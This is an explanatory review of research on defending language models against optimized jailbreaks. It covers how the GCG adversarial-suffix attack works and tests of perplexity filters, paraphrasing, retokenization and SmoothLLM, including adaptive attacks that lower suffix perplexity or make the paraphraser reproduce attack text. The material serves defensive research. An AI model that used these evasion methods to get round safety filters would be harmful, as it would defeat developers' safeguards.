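# Baseline defenses against optimized jailbreaks: perplexity filtering, paraphrasing, retokenization and adversarial training

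## The 2023 study: the attack, the models and the rules of the test

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often telling the model to play a part. In July 2023 researchers released a method that generates jailbreaks automatically by numerical optimization. Two months later Neel Jain, Avi Schwarzschild, Tom Goldstein and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, tested four standard defenses against it. Perplexity filtering rejects input to which a language model assigns a low probability. Paraphrasing uses a second model to rewrite the input before it reaches the first. Retokenization splits the same text into different units, and adversarial training adds attacks to the model's training data. Filtering and paraphrasing worked better than earlier work on image classifiers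 had led researchers to expect, but adversarial training did little.

### Refusals, and how a suffix gets round them

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, picks one, and repeats. A model trained only on internet text will continue any kind of text, including harmful text, so developers train it further. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the two usual steps. Instruction tuning uses example tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers the model towards answers that human raters prefer. After this training, the model usually responds to a harmful request with an apology. But the apology is only the most probable continuation, and the rest of the prompt can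 change the probabilities.

An adversarial suffix shifts them on purpose. It is a short string, often gibberish, that the attacker adds after a request and leaves the request itself in plain words. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the search method that Jain and colleagues set out to stop, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG does not aim at a complete harmful answer, since a request has many possible answers. It aims at an agreeable opening to the reply, because a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. If x is the prompt with its suffix and t is the agreeable opening, the search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

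L(x) = −log p(t | x)

The loss L is low when the model finds the opening likely.

Optimizing a suffix is difficult because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only swap one token for another. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the method, Zou, Wang and colleagues put the vocabulary of a model such as Meta's Llama at about 32,000 tokens. A suffix of 20 tokens therefore allows about 640,000 single swaps, far too many to try at every step. GCG narrows them down with the gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if tokens could blend into one another. Because this estimate is rough, GCG then runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and repeats the process. These trial runs take up most of the computation, which matters for the argument below.

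Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a benchmark that includes 500 harmful instructions, and searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 of them at once. Against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, the suffix worked on 98 of 100 new requests. Suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) the researchers did not have. They counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, and by that measure they broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

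Text attacks had looked weak just a month earlier, when Carlini and colleagues got no more than 8% success against Vicuna with the best older methods. They doubted that this showed Vicuna was robust, so they built test cases in which a working input was known to exist. The same methods failed to find it. A failed attack may therefore show only that the attack was weak, and the same doubt applies to any defense that stops GCG.

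### The precedent of image classifiers

Jain and colleagues chose existing types of defense because they wanted to know how the security of language models differs from that of image classifiers. Researchers had already tested detection, preprocessing and robust training extensively on image classifiers. Perplexity filtering is a form of detection, paraphrasing and retokenization are forms of preprocessing, and adversarial training is the standard form of robust training.

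Defenses against adversarial images had a poor record. In these attacks, an attacker alters an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the published detection methods they tested. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient, which left the classifier's mistakes in place for anyone who could approximate the gradient another way. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training held up better. One classifier trained this way still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, in a test where several of the others scored under 10%.

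By 2020 most researchers proposing defenses were testing them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks redesigned to defeat the particular defense, before publishing them, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their creators' own adaptive tests. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original tests, but they had to be carefully fitted to each defense, and no single method worked on all thirteen.

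Anyone reasoning from this history in 2023 would have expected adversarial training to work better than filters and preprocessing. The study drew attention mainly because the first tests on language models favored filters and preprocessing instead. Those results also warrant suspicion, since defenses for vision models had looked good in their first tests too.

### A limit on computation, and a secret or two

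A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In computer vision, the usual threat model limits how much the attacker can change the input, for example by at most 8/256 of each pixel's range, so that the altered image still looks like the original. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot does not need to disguise the change, because the attack only has to work on the model, so a suffix of obvious nonsense will do.

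Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead. An attack on an image classifier can succeed after a single gradient evaluation, while the text attacks of 2023 needed thousands of model evaluations. They also pointed out that in a continuous problem, allowing a larger change can only help the attacker and requires no extra computation. In a search over tokens, however, a longer suffix enlarges the space to search, so an attacker with fixed computation may do no better or even worse. A limit on computation therefore indirectly limits the length of the suffix.

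Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, later took up the idea and measured the attacker's compute budget in floating-point operations, which do not depend on the hardware. Jonas Geiping co-wrote both papers. Whether making attacks require more computation amounts to security is disputed.

The proposal also covers what the attacker knows. In a white-box test the attacker knows every part of the system, and in a gray-box test key parts, such as the model's weights or the filter, stay secret. Jain and colleagues took gray-box security as the realistic goal. Their simplest reason is that anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need an optimized suffix. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) supports this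 point, citing several papers in which a small amount of fine-tuning made a model's responses more harmful. Jain and colleagues also observed that researchers had not achieved perfect white-box robustness even against tiny changes to images, and that working systems such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters.

I think the argument from fine-tuning is sound for models that people can download. It is incomplete for models behind a company's interface, because GCG suffixes found on open models had already worked on closed ones. A gray-box defense relies on attacks against the defense itself transferring badly, which nobody had shown in 2023. Jain and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on their defenses, as a harder test than they thought most deployments would face.

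The later paper *Position* (2025) is more pessimistic about the move from images to text. It argues that adversarial machine learning for language models is making no progress, and that the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for images. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure, so it is less clear what would count as a successful defense.

### The set-up and the undefended models

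Jain and colleagues kept the default settings of the GCG attack but changed the models. They searched for 20-token suffixes over 500 steps, on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. Each step took 513 evaluations per model, one for the gradient and 512 for trial swaps, for a total of 513,000 evaluations. They then tested the suffixes on these two models and on three others not used in the search. All five were open chat models with six or seven billion parameters.

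| Model | Attack success rate, no defense | Part of the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 0.96 | Yes |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.79 | Yes |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | No |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 0.12 | No |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.04 | No |

Without the suffix, Vicuna answered only about 5% of the same requests, so nearly all of its 0.79 is due to the attack. Guanaco answered 31% of the requests without the suffix, and Falcon answered 78%. Falcon's rate was lower with the suffix, at 0.70, so it reflects how seldom Falcon refused anything more than how well GCG works. The low rates for MPT and ChatGLM show that these suffixes transferred badly to them, but a search run directly on either model might still have succeeded.

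Even a preprocessing step that removes the suffix perfectly can only lower the rate at which a model answers harmful requests to its bare-request rate, which is almost a third for Guanaco.

### What counted as success

Jain and colleagues followed the scoring rule in Zou and colleagues' code, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 29 listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The rule takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it errs in both directions. It counts a reply that rambles or changes the subject as a success for the attacker, and it counts a fully compliant reply as a refusal if it contains "illegal" or "OpenAI", which are both on the list.

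In practice the first error seems to be more common. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same GCG attacks on AdvBench by refusal phrases and by a judge model, GPT-4o, which read each reply and decided whether it was harmful. The attack success rate was lower with the judge, dropping from 93.3% to 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 68.7% to 39.9% on LLaMA-3.2-1B, both small models.

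Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a wider gap on Vicuna-7B itself. With 50 AdvBench requests, GCG scored 0.90 by refusal phrases and 0.34 by a judge model, while the bare requests scored 0.30 and 0.24. GCG therefore tripled the success rate by the first measure but added ten percentage points by the second. They ran GCG for half as many steps as Jain and colleagues did and sampled replies with some randomness, so the figures do not apply directly to the earlier study. But other attacks showed the same pattern. Across eight of them and three models, the average success rate was 68.3% by refusal phrases and 26.8% by the judge. One cause was clear in the attacks that translate a request into a rare language. Of 50 Vicuna replies that Nguyen and colleagues read, 31 only translated the request back into English, without apologizing or answering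 it.

Judge models make mistakes too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated evaluators with human labels, and the best agreed with people on 92.3% of one dataset. Phrase matching was not among the six, but *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) included it and reported a marked lack of correlation with human judgments.

Jain and colleagues applied the same rule before and after each defense, so a large fall in the attack success rate still means that many more replies contained a refusal. The absolute rates are less reliable, because a defense that garbles the input may also confuse the model, and the rule counts a confused reply without an apology as a successful attack. The rule may therefore understate the benefit of some forms of preprocessing. AdvBench is also repetitive. Meade and colleagues point out that 25 of its instructions include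 the word "bomb", so a suffix that works on one instruction may succeed repeatedly on similar ones.

### Small models with thin safety training

The choice of models limits the results more than the scoring does. Meade and colleagues note that Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT-7B-Chat had no safety training with RLHF or direct preference optimization, a related technique that also learns from preferred answers. Such models do refuse many plain requests, but in experiments on 13 open models, GCG found working suffixes for them faster and more often than for models with that training. Boreiko and colleagues measured plain GCG's success rate at 70% on Vicuna-13B and 9% on Llama3-8b, and Tan and colleagues measured it at 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B.

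Newer models can still be jailbroken. In the same comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, a different search method had an average success rate of 0.89 across ten models, including Llama3-8b. They also criticize the 2023 study, arguing that the low success of its adaptive attacks on perplexity filters, even against a model as weak as Vicuna, gave a false sense of security. The 2023 study therefore shows how four defenses performed against one optimizer, on models that were easy to jailbreak and not very inclined to refuse.

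Jain and colleagues called their work a jumping-off point and ended it with five open questions. Which defenses can a developer rely on in deployment with little effect on harmless use? Does an adaptive attack built on a stand-in system transfer to a gray-box system whose details are secret? Can anyone find an approximation to adversarial training that works and takes little enough computation to run on language models? Can anyone prove a lower bound on the computation needed to attack a given defense? Will someone develop text optimizers strong enough to make language models as hard to defend as image classifiers?

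## Perplexity filtering: rejecting text that a language model finds improbable

GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the reply, whether or not they make sense together, so its suffixes look unlike ordinary text. A perplexity filter uses a language model's token probabilities to measure how improbable a prompt is, and rejects prompts that score too high.

### How the two filters score a prompt

For a prompt x of n tokens, log perplexity is the mean negative log probability per token:

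log PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of this mean, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A token with a probability of 5% scores about 3 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 20. A token with a probability of about 1 in 8,100 scores 9 nats.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The whole-prompt filter computes perplexity over the entire prompt. The windowed filter computes it over each 10-token stretch and rejects the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. Both filters used the chat model itself to score the prompt, so the defense needed no second model.

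A hypothetical example shows why the windows matter. Suppose a request has 40 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, and the attacker adds a suffix of 10 tokens at 9 nats each. The whole prompt averages (40 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 50 = 4.2 nats, a perplexity of about 67. The 10-token window that holds the suffix averages 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100. With a threshold of 5 nats, only the windowed filter rejects the prompt. It would still reject the prompt if the suffix were split evenly between two windows, since each would average 6 nats. The whole-prompt average also drops as the request gets longer. With 190 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, it would be 3.3 nats, close to the 3 nats of the request alone.

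Jain and colleagues set the whole-prompt threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, and the windowed threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in those requests. Plain harmful requests therefore pass both filters by design. The filters detect only strange text, so the model itself must refuse harmful text. This gives little protection to Falcon, which seldom refused anything. Because each threshold is a maximum, it also depends on a single request or window in the benchmark and varies with the model used to compute perplexity.

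### What the filters caught, and what they cost

Perplexity filtering caught nearly all unmodified GCG attacks. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacked prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other four models. The windowed filter let none through on any model.

Jain and colleagues measured how often each filter wrongly rejects ordinary instructions, using prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness. The whole-prompt filter rejected 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, but the rates varied widely between models.

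| Model | Benign prompts rejected, whole-prompt filter | Benign prompts rejected, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

On ChatGLM and MPT, the windowed filter rejected slightly fewer benign prompts than the whole-prompt filter. This is possible because each filter had its own threshold.

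Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so at these false-positive rates most rejected prompts would be harmless. If 10 prompts in 10,000 carried an adversarial suffix, a filter with the average windowed rate would reject nearly 900 harmless prompts to stop those 10. Jain and colleagues called rejecting one benign query in ten untenable. They suggested keeping the filter as a first stage, where a high perplexity score would send the prompt to another defense or help moderators find malicious users.

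### An attacker who knows about the filter

For the white-box test, Jain and colleagues added a penalty for high perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimizes:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

L_target is GCG's original loss. L_ppl is low when the language model assigns the suffix a high probability, and the weight α sets the balance between the two losses. The experiment tested six values of α from 0 to 1 on 100 AdvBench requests.

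As the weight α rose, the attack success rate soon fell below the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. GCG could not find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues contrasted this with computer vision, where they would expect an optimizer to satisfy such a combined objective easily. The largest weight at which the attack still worked was 0.1. At that weight, almost every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

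They then varied the suffix length, keeping the weight at 0.1. The first two columns of figures below show their results for a window of 10 tokens, the best window length on average. The last two are calculated from the first two.

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter | Both, if independent | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% | 32% |
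| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% | 27% |

The success rate and the pass rate were measured separately, so they don't show what share of attacks both jailbroke the model and passed the filter. For 10-token suffixes, that share could be anywhere from zero to 32%. It was probably towards the lower end, because the search had trouble finding suffixes that were both fluent and effective.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the defense "succeeds, even in the white-box setting", against the optimizers then available. Their figures support this only weakly. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10, about the simplest change an attacker could make, raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and nearly doubled the pass rate. There was no reason to think this change made the attack as strong as it could be. A white-box attacker can also run the filter privately and submit only the prompts that pass,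 which takes a few more searches at a pass rate of one in three. The whole-prompt filter did worse still, because nearly every prompt optimized with the penalty passed it.

### Using length and position as well as perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) proposed a similar filter in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, a few days before the Maryland study appeared, and worked mainly on its false positives. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every one that counted as a real attack was above 200. They also collected about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high-scoring benign prompts were often single words or short phrases, and they tended to contain mathematics, program code, misspellings, odd symbols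 or languages other than English.

Many of the benign prompts with extreme perplexity scores were very short, while a prompt with an adversarial suffix is fairly long because it contains a complete request and then the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length in tokens. Its F2 score was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000 and 83.3% for a threshold of 400. The F2 score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the filter flags) and gives recall more weight.

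On the test set, the filter caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of other English text. Alon and Kamfonas ran the published GCG code unchanged, so the attacks were not adaptive. They expected attacks optimized against the filter to have lower perplexity.

Other researchers score tokens individually, which can show where the suffix is in a prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes two algorithms that flag improbable tokens and take their neighbours into account, because a run of rare words is much more suspicious than a single one in a normal sentence. The output is a heatmap laid over the text.

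Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, took this further with a method from industrial quality control. Their detector tracks next-token entropy, which is high when many different tokens could plausibly come next. It takes the median entropy over the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions, which come before the user's message) as a baseline. For each token t of the user's message it then computes Z_t, the distance of the entropy above that baseline in units of its usual spread, and keeps a running total:

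W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

In ordinary text, the entropy fluctuates around the baseline and the total keeps returning to zero. A suffix that keeps the entropy high makes the total climb until it crosses a threshold. The last point where the total was zero gives an estimate of where the suffix begins.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attacks from five methods, several of which aim for fluent text, and 1,012 benign prompts sampled to have the same perplexities as the fluent attacks. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity did no better than chance. Across six models, the best windowed filter for each reached an F1 score (precision and recall with equal weight) between 0.74 and 0.83, and the new detector reached 0.77 to 0.85. The gain was largest on LLaMA-2-7B, at 0.82 against 0.74, and practically zero on Vicuna-7B. The new detector had a clearer advantage in locating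 the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of its alarms fell wholly inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed filters of various lengths. Many of the windowed filters' alarms came from windows that straddled the suffix boundary, and others came from benign prompts.

In a side experiment, they kept the same running total but replaced entropy with negative log probabilities, which are used to compute perplexity. On LLaMA-2-7B this version scored 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the entropy version. Most of the improvement over the 2023 filter therefore came from adding up evidence token by token, and the filter's fixed window seems to have been a weaker part of its design than perplexity itself.

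Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried the detector as a low-compute first stage, the role Jain and colleagues had suggested. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, they called Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, only on prompts the detector scored highly. This avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard's first version, with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.81 when Llama Guard checked every prompt. A windowed perplexity filter in the same position avoided 18%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers may learn to write suffixes that keep entropy steady, which would give the detector the same problem that perplexity filters faced.

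### A stronger attack on the same filter

In a harder test of the windowed filter, Boreiko and colleagues used a different search method, a random search that needs no gradients, and adapted it to the filter. They attacked Llama-2-7B, which has much more safety training than Vicuna, and used a judge model to decide whether each reply was harmful. The figures below come from 50 harmful requests.

| Defense on Llama-2-7B | Attack success rate | Median computation (floating-point operations) |
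|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| N-gram filter | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 62% | 23.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The windowed filter lowered the success rate by 28 percentage points and multiplied the attack's median computation by about seven. Every prompt from this attack also passed a whole-prompt filter. The claim that optimizers could not get past a perplexity filter therefore no longer holds. The discussion of adversarial training below covers whether a sevenfold increase in computation counts as security.

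The N-gram filter in the table is their own alternative, which uses no neural network. It computes perplexity over windows of 8 tokens from counts of how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. The attack succeeded equally often against both filters and needed only about 1.5 times the original computation against the N-gram filter. Boreiko and colleagues take this as evidence that the model-based filter mostly increases the computation an attack needs, which can make a system look safer than it is in a test with a fixed compute budget.

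GCG itself performed better in these tests than in 2023. An N-gram filter stopped nearly all unmodified GCG attacks, but the adapted version succeeded almost as often as ordinary GCG did without a filter. On Vicuna-13B the success rates were 60% for the adapted version and 70% for ordinary GCG. Averaged over ten models, they were 24% and 28%.

The comparison with 2023 is inexact because the new filters were far more lenient. Boreiko and colleagues set their thresholds so that 99.9% of natural text would pass, while the windowed filter of 2023 rejected almost 9% of benign prompts. When they tightened the N-gram filter until only 95% of natural text passed, they had difficulty getting their best attack above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. They add that the extra rejections might not be acceptable in practice. The 62% success rate was therefore measured against a filter that rarely rejects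 an English-speaking user's prompts, and a filter as strict as the 2023 one might have blocked more attacks.

Users of other languages would notice even the lenient setting. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into twelve languages and ran the N-gram filter on them. These were plain requests with no suffix, so every rejection was a false alarm about the style of the text. In English the filter rejected one request, or 0.3%. The rates in the other languages were:

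| Language | Requests rejected | Language | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | Chinese | 0.0% |

The filter would reject more than a quarter of these requests in German or Spanish and two thirds in Finnish, so Boreiko and colleagues' description of it as generalizing well on average is hard to accept for a public service. They built the filter from a text collection that is officially English only, and they recommend a better balance of languages and tokenizers suited to each.

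### Where perplexity filters remain in use

Fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play stories and invented personas, pass perplexity filters because they read like ordinary text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 such prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models. They evaluated the same 600 conversations at each of five perplexity thresholds, which gave 3,000 overlapping records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak had worked. The attacks scored at or below the level of benign prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most harmless traffic.

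The filters nevertheless remain in use because they need little compute and gibberish attacks still exist. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check for production systems in the documentation of NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. LLM Guard, another popular toolkit, includes a gibberish scanner, a trained model with much the same purpose. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks (2025)* used both that scanner and a whole-prompt perplexity filter as defenses.

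*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections (2025)* describes how Google DeepMind considered both kinds of perplexity filter for Gemini. The filter is meant to catch instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, and it scores only that material. Filtering can add almost nothing to the cost of serving the model, because the model already computes the probabilities. However, code, web addresses and mathematics are likely to cause false positives, as they did for Alon and Kamfonas in 2023.

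*Broken-Token (2025)* describes a related but simpler filter that uses no language model. It detects requests that an attacker has encoded or enciphered, using only the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer gives a string its own token if the string was common in the tokenizer's training data. Encoded text contains few common strings, so it breaks into many short tokens, which lowers the average.

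Researchers now routinely test new attacks against the filter. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning (2025)* calls perplexity analysis "the established detection method" and applies the 10-token window to a model's replies instead of its prompts, with the threshold set for at most 5% false positives. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) call the defense "quite primitive", but they still tested their attack against it and found that the filter offered little protection.

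## Paraphrasing and retokenization: changing the input before the model reads it

A GCG suffix is an exact sequence of tokens, so a small change to it may undo the attack. But an ordinary request usually keeps its meaning when someone rewords or misspells it. Preprocessing defenses therefore alter every input before the model reads it, to try to break the suffix without changing the request's meaning.

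### Rewriting the prompt with a second model

In the paraphrase defense, a second language model rewrites each prompt, and the protected model receives only the rewritten version. Jain and colleagues adapted the idea from defenses for images, in which a generative model encodes a picture and then redraws it, ideally without the attacker's changes. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, to paraphrase the prompts, with a one-line instruction and a 100-token limit on the output. They tested the defense on Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca-7B, another open model trained to follow instructions.

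| Model | Harmful requests answered, no attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. The paraphraser, GPT-3.5-turbo, usually restated the harmful request in plain words and left out the gibberish, and the target model then refused as it would have without the suffix. No attack that had failed on Vicuna succeeded after paraphrasing.

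Paraphrasing barely helped Alpaca because the model answers 95% of harmful requests even without the adversarial suffix. With paraphrasing, the rate was still slightly lower, at 88%. Jain and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes detected a harmful request and refused to paraphrase it, so the request never reached Alpaca. An attacker therefore has to get past the safety training of two models, although this benefit comes from the choice of paraphraser, not from paraphrasing itself.

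The defense also made answers to harmless instructions worse. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally GPT-3.5-turbo answered the instruction instead of rewording it, so Vicuna received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts that contain worked examples. A 100-token limit would also rule out most prompts that include a document.

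### What a paraphrase keeps

The suffix may carry some meaning, however. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, used Vicuna-13B to paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and examined the results. Seventeen paraphrases dropped the suffix, and the other 83 turned it into a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone, a poem, a piece of code or an answer in Korean. These instructions resemble the tricks people use in handwritten jailbreaks.

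A paraphraser could be adding meaning that a gibberish suffix doesn't have, so Ji and colleagues tested this with human evaluators. Each evaluator saw one reply from the model and paraphrases of two prompts with the same harmful request but different suffixes, then guessed which prompt had produced the reply. They guessed correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Evidently, some of the meaning in the paraphrases had also influenced the model's reply to the original gibberish.

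This suggests that the attack may not depend entirely on exact tokens. A paraphraser that tries to preserve everything may pass on part of the attack in fluent English. When Ji and colleagues tested the 2023 defense, GCG still succeeded on 20% of requests to Vicuna-13B after paraphrasing. They used a different model and scoring method from Jain and colleagues, so the gap between 20% and 5% has several possible causes.

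### An attack on the paraphraser

An attacker who knows about the defense can try to make the paraphraser write the adversarial text. In the attack Jain and colleagues describe, the attacker first finds text that jailbreaks the protected model, then searches for an input that makes the paraphraser return that text word for word. They tried the second stage with GCG on an open-weight model, and the paraphraser reproduced all ten tokens of the target text. They concluded that existing optimizers seemed able to defeat paraphrasing in a white-box setting, but not the perplexity filter.

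The evidence is a single demonstration, with no success rate and no measurement of how often the reproduced text then jailbroke the protected model. Jain and colleagues also identify the attacked paraphraser inconsistently, as LLaMA-2-7B-chat in the main text and Vicuna-7B in the appendix, which matters because Llama 2 has much more safety training. The input was far longer than the ten tokens it produced, and it was gibberish, so a perplexity filter in front of the paraphraser would probably have caught it.

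Jain and colleagues did not test the more realistic gray-box case, in which a company keeps its paraphraser and instructions secret. They thought this secrecy would make an attack harder.

### Splitting words into smaller tokens

Retokenization is a milder change that leaves every character of the prompt in place. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list, learned from the pairs that occurred most often in a large body of text. If the last merge for "studying" joins "study" and "ing", and the tokenizer skips that merge, the model reads two tokens instead of one.

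BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2019, skips merges at random. At a rate of 0 the tokenizer works normally, and at a rate of 1 it splits the text into characters or bytes. Jain and colleagues expected models to still handle ordinary text because training data already contains many misspelled and oddly broken words, whereas an adversarial suffix may depend on one particular combination of tokens. The main computational drawback is that the same text takes more tokens.

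They tried rates from 0 to 0.8 and averaged four runs at each. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Model | With suffix, normal tokens | With suffix, 40% dropout | No suffix, normal tokens | No suffix, 40% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Guanaco | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Falcon | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Retokenization was much weaker than paraphrasing. At the best dropout rate, more than half the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still worked. Retokenization also weakened the models' refusals. Vicuna answered 11% of harmful requests without an adversarial suffix, up from 6%, and at higher dropout rates Guanaco answered about as many harmful requests without the suffix as with it. Jain and colleagues checked by hand that the replies were coherent. They suggest that the models had learned to refuse only normally tokenized requests,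 and that developers could correct this by adding BPE-dropout to the fine-tuning data.

The refusal-phrase rule makes results at high dropout rates hard to interpret. In one example at a rate of 0.8, Vicuna apologized and asked for clarification because it had not understood the question. The rule counts the apology as a refusal, so making the prompt unreadable is scored as a successful defense.

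At 40%, dropout also worsened responses to harmless prompts, lowering the AlpacaEval win rate from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack whose suffix consisted of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves the tokenizer little to split. With 40% dropout, it succeeded on 11% of requests to Vicuna, 50% to Guanaco and 81% to Falcon. It beat the original suffix only on Falcon, and only slightly. But they optimized this suffix with normal tokenization and switched the dropout on afterwards. On Vicuna it succeeded only 7% of the time with no defense, which is too rarely to test one. A proper test would average the loss over many random tokenizations during the search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of averaging against randomized image defenses in 2018.

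### Voting over several altered copies

A single random change may miss the part of the suffix that matters, so Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, alter several copies of the prompt and combine the outcomes. They first tested how fragile GCG suffixes are. Unaltered suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Some kinds of random edit reduced the success rate to below 1% when they changed 10% of a suffix's characters.

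SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because it may or may not contain a suffix. The model answers every copy, an automatic check marks each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority. With more than six copies and random character replacement, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With two copies and q at 10%, it was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

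Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and suffix, they compute α, the probability that one altered copy does not jailbreak the model. The probability that the vote blocks the attack is then

P(blocked) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

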